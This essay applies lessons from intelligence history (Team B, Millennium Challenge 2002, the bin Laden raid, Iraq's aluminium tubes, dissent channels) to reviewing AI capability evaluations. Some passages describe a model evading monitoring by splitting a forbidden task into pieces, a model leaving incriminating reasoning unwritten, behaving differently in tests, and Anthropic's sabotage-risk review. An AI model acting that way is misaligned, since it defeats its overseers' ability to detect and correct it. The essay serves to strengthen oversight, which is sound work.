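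Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock gave two reasons in 2018 to expect problems with structured techniques in general. First, most biases have an opposite, so training analysts to avoid overconfidence may worsen the judgement of those who are already underconfident. Second, splitting one judgement into dozens of small ratings creates more chances for random error. In Dhami's experiment, only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently.

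We can't learn much about pressure from any of this. The analysts had no reason to hope that the captured man was a Conda, and no director had announced that he was. To test resistance to pressure, researchers could compare people who use the method with people who don't, and tell half of each group which answer their superiors preferred. If the method worked, the hint would shift its users' answers less than it shifted the others'. A company could run this test cheaply with old test results and staff who didn't know the original assessment's conclusion.

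### Simple arithmetic and short training

The same 50 analysts' estimates became much more accurate after the researchers adjusted them. Making each analyst's four probabilities add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging those of only three analysts achieved most of that further gain.

If a tester assigns probabilities of 60% to inability, 40% to weak elicitation and 20% to holding back, the total is 120%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 brings the total to 100% and gives 50%, 33% and 17%.

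Averaging the analysts' answers reduced the error partly because averages avoid extreme values. When the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, and averaging random numbers did not. The analysts' answers therefore contained some knowledge that individual mistakes had obscured.

Averaging testers' estimates offers little protection from pressure because it cancels only the errors that testers don't share, and adding more testers has the same limit. Suppose five testers' estimates of a danger scatter around the right figure with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their average will have a standard deviation of about 9 points. But if all five know the launch date and lower their estimates by 15 points, the average will also be 15 points too low. Testers should at least write down their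 figures privately, before they meet and before a senior person speaks.

Training can help a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. A lesson of less than an hour on common errors in judging probabilities consistently improved accuracy, by 6 to 11% compared with no training. Practice also helped.

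Dhami and colleagues point to other approaches that have some evidence behind them. In earlier experiments, people gave more accurate probabilities when the question spelled out both possibilities, such as whether a model can or cannot do a task. People were also less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if it had supported the opposite conclusion. That exercise comes closer than most techniques to correcting for a preferred conclusion. A team that wants to exclude a high score because of a software fault can ask whether it would have excluded a low score for the same reason. But the team answers that question itself, so someone who badly wants the exclusion can still say yes.

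No single technique suits every evaluation. The National Research Council, in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), argued that analysts need to know which technique fits which problem. A matrix may help a team that can't explain a surprising score, but it may waste time when observers have clearly seen the model complete the dangerous task.

### Keeping score

A company can learn how accurate its evaluators' judgements are by comparing them with what happens. Intelligence agencies were slow to do this. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) recounts that experts who made political forecasts in the late 1980s often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. Even so, the intelligence community's research agency held a forecasting competition only when prompted by a 2011 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which stressed the need to track analysts'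 accuracy.

One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

Starting in 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published accuracy scores for more than 2,000 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they were too cautious. Events they called probable happened more often than their figures implied. Mandel and Barnes could correct much of this by mathematically moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Their findings complicate the usual view that analysts are overconfident and need techniques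 that slow them down.

Analysts were most cautious where they were likely to feel most accountable for their forecasts. Pressure may therefore have made them vaguer without moving them towards anybody's preferred answer. An AI evaluator could likewise write that a danger "cannot be excluded" when the evidence points fairly clearly one way or the other.

AI testers can't score forecasts of catastrophe, but they can score smaller predictions, such as whether a second team will beat the first team's result by ten points, or whether outside users will get past a safeguard within a month of release. They may never be able to score the most useful warnings fairly, because those warnings lead to safeguards, and no one can then observe what would have happened without the safeguards.

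Scores can also reveal slanted judgements if there are enough judgements to score. Suppose a tester believes that each of ten dangerous abilities has a 60% chance of turning up in later tests, but reports 30% to please a manager. If the tester is right, about six will turn up instead of the three that the reports imply. If 30% were correct and the abilities were independent, six or more would turn up only about 5% of the time. The same arithmetic would expose a tester who habitually exaggerated, but it could not detect a single slanted forecast.

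### Whom the evaluators answer to

Psychologists have directly studied the pressure of expecting to justify a judgement to somebody else, and Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999. In typical experiments, people give an opinion after learning that they will have to explain it. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, while those who don't know tend to reason more carefully and prepare for objections from several sides. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion mostly look for ways to defend it.

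Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when their audience is well informed, wants accuracy, and asks how they reached their judgement. Testers who report to an executive with a public launch date are in nearly the opposite position, as is a researcher who presents results to colleagues who have campaigned for a pause. The five Anthropic employees who received follow-up questions about their survey answers could probably guess which answer the company hoped for.

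A developer could imitate the better conditions by telling the testers at the start that an expert reviewer will question them about their reasoning. It would choose the reviewer at random from a panel with mixed opinions, only after the testers submitted their conclusion, so they would have to prepare both for a reviewer who doubted the danger and for one who feared it.

This might work less well in a company than in a laboratory. Many of the experiments used students with little at stake, and a tester's manager will still decide on promotions whoever the reviewer is. But the research explains why adding reviews can make things worse. If testers know that every reviewer favours the launch, each additional review gives them another reason to favour it too.

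The reviewer also has to decide whether to judge the analysts' procedure or their results. In 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers described how intelligence agencies swing between errors, with critics blaming them for missing one threat, such as the attacks of September 2001, and then for exaggerating the next, such as Iraq's weapons. If managers judge analysts only by whether they followed the procedure, the analysts learn to fill in forms, but judging only by results may punish sound reasoning when the outcome was bad luck. Hindsight makes this worse, because critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done, as the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* points out.

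Tetlock and Mellers wanted political opponents to agree on measures of accuracy in advance, so that both sides could trust that nobody had slanted the estimates. They also wanted agencies to use those measures to find out which procedures work. A developer and one of its critics could similarly agree on a fair list of 50 predictions about a new model before either knew the answers.

### The case for leaving a trail

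Defenders of structured techniques can accept most of the experimental results and still recommend a matrix. Heuer suggested the method for controversial issues, where analysts want an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, writes that such techniques "force analysts to articulate reasoning". Artner and colleagues add that readers who can see the reasoning can try other assumptions. Anyone asked to change a conclusion then has to change the written reasoning too, and others may notice.

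This is a better argument for the techniques than accuracy, and it concerns pressure directly. But it has hardly been tested, and Dhami's experiment gives some reason for doubt. In the trained group, nine of 25 analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Anyone who had the matrix could see the mismatch, but a reader who learned only that the analysts had used a structured technique would have trusted the conclusion more than it deserved. People can also fill in a matrix after they have made up their minds.

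The trail is therefore much more useful if the team saves dated versions and records who changed each rating and why. In the hacking example, suppose someone changes the rating for clean transcripts from −1 to −2 the day after a meeting with the head of product, and inability becomes the leading explanation. The tester may have read more transcripts that morning, in which case the log should include how many and what they contained. If the log gives no reason, an outside reviewer can ask why the rating changed, and can ask before the release if the company has given the reviewer access by then.

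## Setting up a red team that challenges the conclusion

A log of changed ratings is only useful if someone checks it for mistakes. A company can give this job to a red team, a group it assigns to attack a conclusion or plan. AI developers mostly use the term for model red-teaming, in which people attack the model itself, for example by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. Suppose a company has concluded that its model can't take over a corporate network. People doing model red-teaming would try to make the model do it, but they might never check the reasoning in the company's report. A red team attacking the conclusion would ask whether the practice networks were realistic, why the testers discarded four runs, and whether the evidence fits the opposite conclusion just as well.

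### Who picks the team and who has to answer it

Whoever picks a red team's members largely decides which objections they will raise, just as whoever picks the testers can influence their results. The members need the transcripts, the discarded runs and the earlier drafts, and they need to be able to question the testers. If they see only the finished report, they can check its logic but can't tell what the testers left out.

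A good time for the red team to start is when the testers have a draft conclusion and there is still enough time to rerun a test. Before that, the red team has no conclusion to challenge, and after the launch has been announced, accepting its objections would embarrass the company.

The red team should report to whoever approves the release. If it reports to the head of testing, it depends on the person it is criticising to pass on its objections. Someone should also have to answer each serious objection in writing before the decision, even if the answer is that the objection is wrong. Without this requirement, an executive can thank the team and proceed without addressing its objections.

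### Team B

In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Gerald Ford came to believe that the US intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union's nuclear forces. The board had some grounds for this, since the agencies had predicted in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and it had 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The board proposed letting outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether it supported other conclusions. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the idea off. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976, when Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described the experiment as a way to placate Ford's critics.

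Team B consisted of three outside teams. Two examined technical questions, Soviet low-altitude air defences and the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. A CIA memo, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), lists Paul Wolfowitz and the retired general Daniel Graham among those at that team's first meeting in August, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. All were known for their hard line on the Soviet Union. Members of the board that had made the complaint helped to choose them.

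The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the choice of members for Pipes's team on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. The team also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, though the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee thought the two technical teams were much more useful because there was real give-and-take.

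Two senators defended the choice of members. One of them, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, argued that a team meant to test an official view should consist of people who disagree with it. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that the agencies had exaggerated. This is a good argument for a one-sided red team, provided its readers treat its report as one side's case. But the board chose both the critics and the direction of their criticism. A team of missile-gap sceptics would have judged the Soviet threat to be smaller than the agencies did, and a board that believed the agencies were underestimating the threat was unlikely to commission one.

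Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say who was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. Soviet documents have since made it possible to check the missile estimates. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these documents with the American figures. Missile accuracy here means the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land, so a smaller number is better for the attacker.

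| Soviet missiles | US estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, before Team B | about 470 m | 650–700 m |
| The same missiles, after Team B | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The agencies had already overrated the accuracy of the first missiles, and their estimates moved further from the truth after Team B challenged them. To illustrate the effect, suppose a warhead destroys an American missile silo if it lands within 400 metres (an invented figure). If misses follow a normal distribution around the target, as is usually assumed, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((400/*r*)²), where *r* is the accuracy in metres. The chance is 39% at 470 metres and 50% at 400, but only 20% at 700. Podvig considers the revision from 470 to 400 metres minor in itself, but it became important when combined with later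 estimates that the improved missiles were even better. By his calculation, the Soviet Union in 1991 had barely reached the ability to destroy American silos that the agencies had credited it with a decade earlier.

The senators had praised the technical teams, one of which covered missile accuracy. An open, expert and constructive exchange can therefore still make an estimate worse.

Soviet intentions are harder to check. Pipes's team held that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that former Soviet officials, interviewed after the Cold War, described a military that felt insecure and believed the United States was preparing to strike first. The officials had a reason to present themselves as defensive, but their account gets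 some support from the fact that Soviet missiles were too inaccurate for a first strike meant to destroy American silos.

Team B gets the highest of the four grades because its criticism had a large effect on the official estimates of both Soviet missiles and Soviet intentions, though much of that effect was harmful. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that a newspaper was wrong to claim Team B had completely reversed the 1976 estimate. Arms Control Wonk (2012) places Team B at the turning point between estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s.

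### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held an exercise to test a new way of fighting, which it called rapid decisive operations. US Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, counted more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations, some using real equipment and some in simulations. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, calls it the most ambitious and costly military simulation the country had held. The American side, Blue, had weapons that planners expected to exist in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, Red. Officials had promised Blue an opponent who could think, adapt and win.

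Van Riper saw a large American fleet assembling off his coast and received an ultimatum, so he struck first with aircraft and missiles. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost many ships, including major warships. The exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost four, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers had chosen that number to leave Blue enough ships to continue. An error in the simulation had helped Red, but correcting it would have saved only one cruiser.

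Two days later the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and giving orders to his chief of staff. The controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to capture four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue's reconnaissance failed to find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

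The controllers had practical reasons for some of these decisions. Thousands of real troops had fixed landing dates, and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted two years of preparation. Some limits on Red came from computers that were also handling real deployments. Van Riper himself rated several of the constraints as minor. Restoring the fleet sensibly let the training continue, but it ruined the test. The controllers could have recorded Red's victory as the result, then restored the ships and labelled everything afterwards as practice.

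Van Riper was defending his own performance, but the command acknowledged his main point in its own review: it had limited Red's freedom so that Blue would win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. Red's challenge gets the second grade. It reached the officers in charge, since they reversed it. The Pentagon declassified part of Van Riper's report only in 2024.

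An AI company could make the same mistake in good faith. Suppose a red team shows that a model can get past the company's monitoring by splitting a forbidden task into small pieces. The managers ask the team to set that method aside so that the rest of the assessment can finish on time. This is fine if the final report opens with the method. If the report covers only the later tests, the monitoring will look effective because the red team had to stop using the method that beat it.

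### The reviews before the bin Laden raid

In 2010 CIA officers followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and came to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living there. No one had a clear photograph of him or a source who had seen him. Officials argued through the following spring over how likely it was that he was there.

The CIA had its analysts look for other explanations. In late April 2011, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, also asked a few analysts who hadn't worked on the case to challenge the conclusion that bin Laden was living in the Abbottabad compound, and gave them only a couple of days. By Peter Bergen's account in *Manhunt* (2012), they considered other people who might be hiding there and found that none fitted the evidence better than bin Laden. Still, the lowest estimate in the group put the chance that he was there at about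 40%. Outside the group, a leading CIA analyst put it at 95%, many colleagues said about 80%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%.

Morell told President Barack Obama that the gap came mostly from the analysts' experience and hardly at all from the evidence. Analysts with recent successes against al-Qaeda were confident, while those who had lived through the Iraq failure were wary. Morell thought the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than this one.

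Obama heard Leiter's findings on 28 April and approved the raid the next day. He had decided to treat the question as a coin toss, and later complained to the journalist Mark Bowden of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) that a decision-maker can always condense such a range of estimates into one number. The simple average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is about 69%, well above 50%. But a simple average weights everyone equally, and Obama may have trusted the sceptics more.

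The differences between the estimates may not have mattered. If the benefit of a successful raid is three times the harm of a failed one (these values are invented), the raid makes sense whenever the chance that bin Laden is there exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Every estimate from 40% to 95% supports going ahead, so the red team could have stopped the raid only by pushing the estimate below 25%. People reviewing a conclusion that an AI lacks a dangerous capability could save themselves a lot of work by first asking the executive what probability of danger would change the release decision.

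The review gets the second grade, since Obama heard it and went ahead. Bin Laden was there, so the 40% estimate had a much worse Brier score (0.36) than the 95% estimate (0.0025), but one event can't show which estimate fit the evidence better. The review may also have been useful because it failed to find a better explanation. If Obama had heard only from the CIA team that built the case, he would have had less reason to believe that anyone had looked for one.

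### Israel's devil's advocates

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not go to war without weapons it still lacked, and had explained away signs to the contrary. Afterwards it created a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Israelis often call the unit *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

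The unit's design was strong on paper. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), a paper for the Brookings Institution. Experienced officers whom other analysts respected wrote papers opposing the current assessments. They also explored how things could suddenly get worse, even when nobody expected it. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

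On 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza. Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military published the main findings of its investigations in February 2025. They describe another long-held false assumption: that Israel had deterred Hamas, that Hamas preferred calm, and that any large attack would come with warning. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for an invasion much like the one that came, but officers thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. Later that year, an outside panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the investigations and found several inadequate. It also concluded that the military had received good enough intelligence to do better.

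According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's advocate unit warned senior officers in writing, in the weeks before the attack, that Hamas might be about to start a confrontation, which is a much weaker claim than predicting an invasion. The reports also appeared after the attack, when everyone in military intelligence had a reason to show that they had raised the alarm. If the reports are accurate, the warnings reached people with authority but did not change the assessment or the border defences, so the warnings get the second grade.

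If a unit has to disagree, its objections don't help readers judge which assessments are wrong, and better access can't fix that. Suppose 5% of official assessments are seriously wrong. If the unit objects to all of them, the chance that a challenged assessment is wrong is still 5%. If the unit objects only when it has real doubts, and so challenges 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones, that chance rises to 24%. Senior officers who had read years of contrary papers couldn't easily tell whether a new one was an exercise or a real warning. Each paper could have given the best case against the assessment and, separately, how likely the unit itself thought that case was.

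### People who mean it

Psychologists have found a similar difference between sincere and assigned dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared small groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which one member was assigned to argue for it. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even one known to agree with the assigned position. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues reported that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

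Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments is more encouraging. It found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. This is compatible with Nemeth's finding, because Schwenk mostly compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A company with no sincere dissenters would still do better to appoint a critic than to have none.

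These were mostly short laboratory tasks, and a group can produce more ideas without reaching a truer conclusion. The participants' careers also weren't at risk. In a company, a sincere doubter may stay quiet where an assigned critic would speak, because criticism is the critic's job and the boss can't take it as disloyalty. A good arrangement would formally assign people who already have doubts to argue for them. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 identified five such people. The company asked them to clarify their answers, but it could also have had them spend a week arguing that the model was close to replacing a junior researcher.

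Team B's members were sincere too, so sincerity doesn't protect against one-sided selection. If a company includes people on its red team who think the testers understated the danger, it should also include people who think the testers overstated it.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or escape its control in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The argument depended partly on limits to the model's abilities, such as its unreliability on long and complex tasks. Before publication, METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team both challenged the argument. The report credits the Anthropic team's review to Daniel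 Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

The internal team had access to all the information the report's writers had. Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, saw an unredacted draft and could ask for more information.

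METR's most productive question concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out, and the monitors will then detect nothing wrong. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not had this effect. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that it discovered only because of METR's questions, and wrote that METR's work had sped up changes to its training methods.

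The internal team had the same access and had apparently not cleared this up. It's only one example, but it suggests why a company might want outsiders as well. Colleagues tend to assume that someone else at the company has already settled a basic question.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same answers. This is a clever test because an evasive or mistaken official answer should conflict with what some employees know. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

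METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic fixed. One of the remaining significant issues was that the model might have learned to behave differently in tests without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model wasn't very capable.

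METR's review gets the highest grade for its effect on the report's argument and on how Anthropic trains its models. The internal review is harder to grade because Bowman and colleagues credit the two groups together with substantial revisions to the list of ways a model could cause harm. An outsider can't trace a particular change to the internal stress-testing team alone. The published record supports the second grade for the internal review, though its true effect may have been larger. Some of the most useful discoveries came from neither group. Bowman mentions that the report's writers, while working through their own argument in detail, found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. It turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe.

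Neither review changed the overall conclusion, and neither could have changed the decision to release Claude Opus 4, which had come out in May 2025, before METR's official review began on 20 August. Anthropic's policy didn't require the report for this model, and the company was open about doing it as practice. Because no release depended on the result, the exercise couldn't show how the reviewers, or the executives reading their reviews, would behave if one did.

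The two endorsements also weren't independent. Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR started, and did the same when METR reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Sharing the draft saves time and shows METR which points the internal reviewers doubted, but METR may also adopt their view of which questions are worth asking. METR could reduce that risk and keep the benefits by writing down its own list of problems before opening the internal review.

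Anthropic handled the remaining disagreements well. The writers didn't accept every criticism, and they published all three documents without waiting for a consensus, so readers could see where the reviewers still disagreed.

### When the red team becomes a ritual, or a lobby

A company may keep a red team mainly so that it can say it has one. If the team never changes anything, that is only weak evidence of this. Suppose one in ten of the company's rule-outs is seriously flawed and the red team catches half of those. It would then overturn 5% of the rule-outs it reviews. Even this fairly good team would have a 36% chance of reviewing 20 in a row without overturning any.

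A red team can also have its own preferred conclusion. Its members may owe their budget to their reputation for finding problems, or may have joined because they already thought the company was reckless. A team of loyal employees may lean the other way. Team B shows that a confident, well-connected red team can push an organisation further from the truth, particularly if the people defending the original conclusion are junior and the critics are famous. The defenders should therefore have equal time, equal access to the decision-maker and someone of similar rank on their side. The decision-maker shouldn't automatically choose a midpoint between the two positions, because that rewards whichever side starts with the more extreme claim.

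Companies could test for both problems by planting errors. Someone outside the red team would alter old evaluation reports, some to understate the danger (for example, by removing a run in which the model succeeded) and others to overstate it (for example, by counting a run as a genuine success when the model had found the answer key). The team would review the altered reports among real ones without knowing which were which. If it caught eight of ten understatements but only three of ten overstatements, the company would learn that the team is biased toward finding danger. If it caught almost none of either, the company could not rely on its reviews.

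The team would have to know that planted errors exist, or it would feel tricked. The person who planted them would also have to reveal them before anyone used a report to make a decision. Even then, the test would cover only mistakes that somebody had thought to plant. It would probably miss a shared assumption like the ones in Israel in 1973 and 2023, because whoever designed the test would likely believe it too.

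## Recording dissent and protecting the people who voice it

A red team examines the conclusions that managers give it. But the person who knows what is wrong with an evaluation may be a tester nobody asked, such as an engineer who watched a colleague discard two inconvenient runs. Dissent channels exist for people like that. Five things have to happen for one to work:

1. The person decides to object.
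2. The objection goes on record in that person's own words.
3. It reaches someone with authority while the decision is still open.
4. That someone gives a reasoned reply.
5. The objector keeps their job and their prospects.

Real channels have failed at each of these steps. The fifth step affects the first, because people decide whether to object partly based on what happened to the last colleague who objected.

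### Aluminium tubes and a dissent in brackets

In 2001 American intelligence agencies obtained samples of high-strength aluminium tubes from an intercepted shipment to Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The government's own centrifuge experts, who worked for the Energy Department, disagreed. Specialists at three of the department's laboratories found the dimensions far from ideal for a centrifuge, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*. They thought Iraq wanted the tubes for short-range rockets. But the US Army's experts on conventional weapons considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

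The agencies settled their position for the October 2002 estimate by something close to a vote. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. The Institute writes that this formalised the dispute without resolving it. Equal votes also ignore differences in expertise, since an agency that intercepts phone calls has as much say about centrifuges as the agency that builds them.

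The two dissenters recorded their objections very differently. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) ends with a statement by the State Department's intelligence bureau, in the bureau's own words. The bureau called the evidence of a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme "inadequate to support such a judgment". It also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges and gave reasons that a reader could check, including the huge quantity Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes, and how little it had done to hide the purchases.

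The Energy Department got one sentence in brackets, which agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but assessed that the tubes "probably are not part of the program". The department had rejected the most important evidence but kept the conclusion, relying instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, activity by Iraqi nuclear staff, and reports, some of them from forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. A senior intelligence officer later said that this position had "made sense politically but not substantively", and an analyst said the department hadn't wanted to deny before the war that Iraq was rebuilding the programme (both quoted by the Carnegie Endowment). If they were right, the department failed at the first step, because its leaders didn't object to the conclusion even though its experts had disputed the evidence about the tubes.

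The National Journal (2006) reported that both dissents on the tubes reached President George W. Bush in early October, in a one-page summary which stated that the two departments believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. The dissents therefore get the second of the four grades. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

AI testers could borrow the State Department's format and also require anyone who rejects a major piece of evidence for a rule-out to say whether they would still accept the rule-out without it. This requirement would have forced the Energy Department to defend its position in more than a sentence.

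### Brian Jones and the report he could not see

Brian Jones led the section of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In September 2002 his team read drafts of the government's forthcoming dossier on Iraq. They thought it stated as fact claims that the intelligence only suggested, such as that Iraq had continued to produce chemical weapons and could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Jones put his reservations in a memo to his superiors on 19 September, and his chemical weapons specialist wrote another the next day. The government published the dossier on 24 September without resolving their objections.

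Jones's managers replied that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had a new report that settled the question of chemical weapons but was too secret for his team to see. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Lord Butler's review later found that MI6 should have shown the report to the experts, and that Jones had been right to worry about the wording of the 45-minute claim.

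The memo gets the third grade because it never reached the Joint Intelligence Committee, which was responsible for the dossier's judgements. Jones had written his objection in his own words and kept his job until he retired, but the memo went no further than one level above him. Its main effect came a year later, when he told a public inquiry about it.

A manager who says "we have other evidence, but you can't see it" may be telling the truth, since some evidence about AI models is too sensitive to share widely, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. The objector could then name a colleague who is allowed to see the evidence and can report whether it resolves the objection. In Jones's case, one chemist with the right clearance could have done this in an afternoon.

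### A month's wait for a reply, and a city that fell sooner

The US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel since 1971 that lets diplomats send a message about policy to the secretary of state's planning staff without their superiors' approval. Under the rules in force in 2021, the staff had to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules also forbade reprisals. On paper, the channel covers all five steps.

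On 13 July 2021, 23 members of the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left at the end of August. They asked for evacuation flights to begin by 1 August. Kabul fell to the Taliban on 15 August. A reply within the normal deadline of thirty working days could have arrived as late as 24 August, nine days after the city fell.

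Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the cable and replied to it, and that it had informed his thinking. The first flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States left in late July, much as the diplomats had asked. But the White House had announced its relocation plans in June, before the cable, so it is hard to credit the flights to the dissent, and the cable gets the second grade. An AI company with a 15-day testing period would need to reply to dissent in a day or two, and should not approve the release until it has replied.

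The cable also set off an argument about secrecy. In 2023 House Republicans demanded a copy and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. He resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop writing frankly if politicians could publish what they wrote. Eventually the department let members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read the cable with the signatories' names removed. This worked reasonably well, because legislators need to see warnings that officials ignored, but the people who give those warnings need to be able to do so without becoming witnesses in a political fight.

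The ban on reprisals has a poor early record. In April 1971, 20 American officials in Dacca, in what was then East Pakistan, protested their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killing of civilians. The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed their message, and President Richard Nixon had him recalled. Blood spent years in lesser jobs. Later signatories have mostly fared better, partly because many of them signed together, and a president can remove one consul general more easily than 23 embassy staff.

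### Reactor inspectors who get a written answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has a more demanding procedure for what it calls differing professional opinions. An employee submits a written objection, and a panel of three examines it. The employee can propose candidates for one seat on the panel. A senior manager then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal. The agency can publish the record if the employee agrees. A second procedure, called non-concurrence, lets staff attach an objection to a document before managers sign it.

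Michael Peck's case shows the procedure working as designed. In 2013 Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut until its owner proved it safe. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal. Peck got a long technical answer that outsiders could read and challenge. The second grade seems right for his objection, and a reasoned rejection was a good outcome if the panel was correct.

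The agency has around 3,000 staff but has typically received only a handful of these opinions a year. Staff may agree with most decisions or settle their disagreements informally, but they may also be afraid to file. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and longtime critic of the agency, drew attention to an internal assessment from the early 2010s in which roughly three-quarters of those who had filed an opinion felt they had received worse performance appraisals as a result. The group was small, and people who lose an argument may blame it for a bad appraisal they would have got anyway. But colleagues who hear such stories can't check them and may decide to keep quiet.

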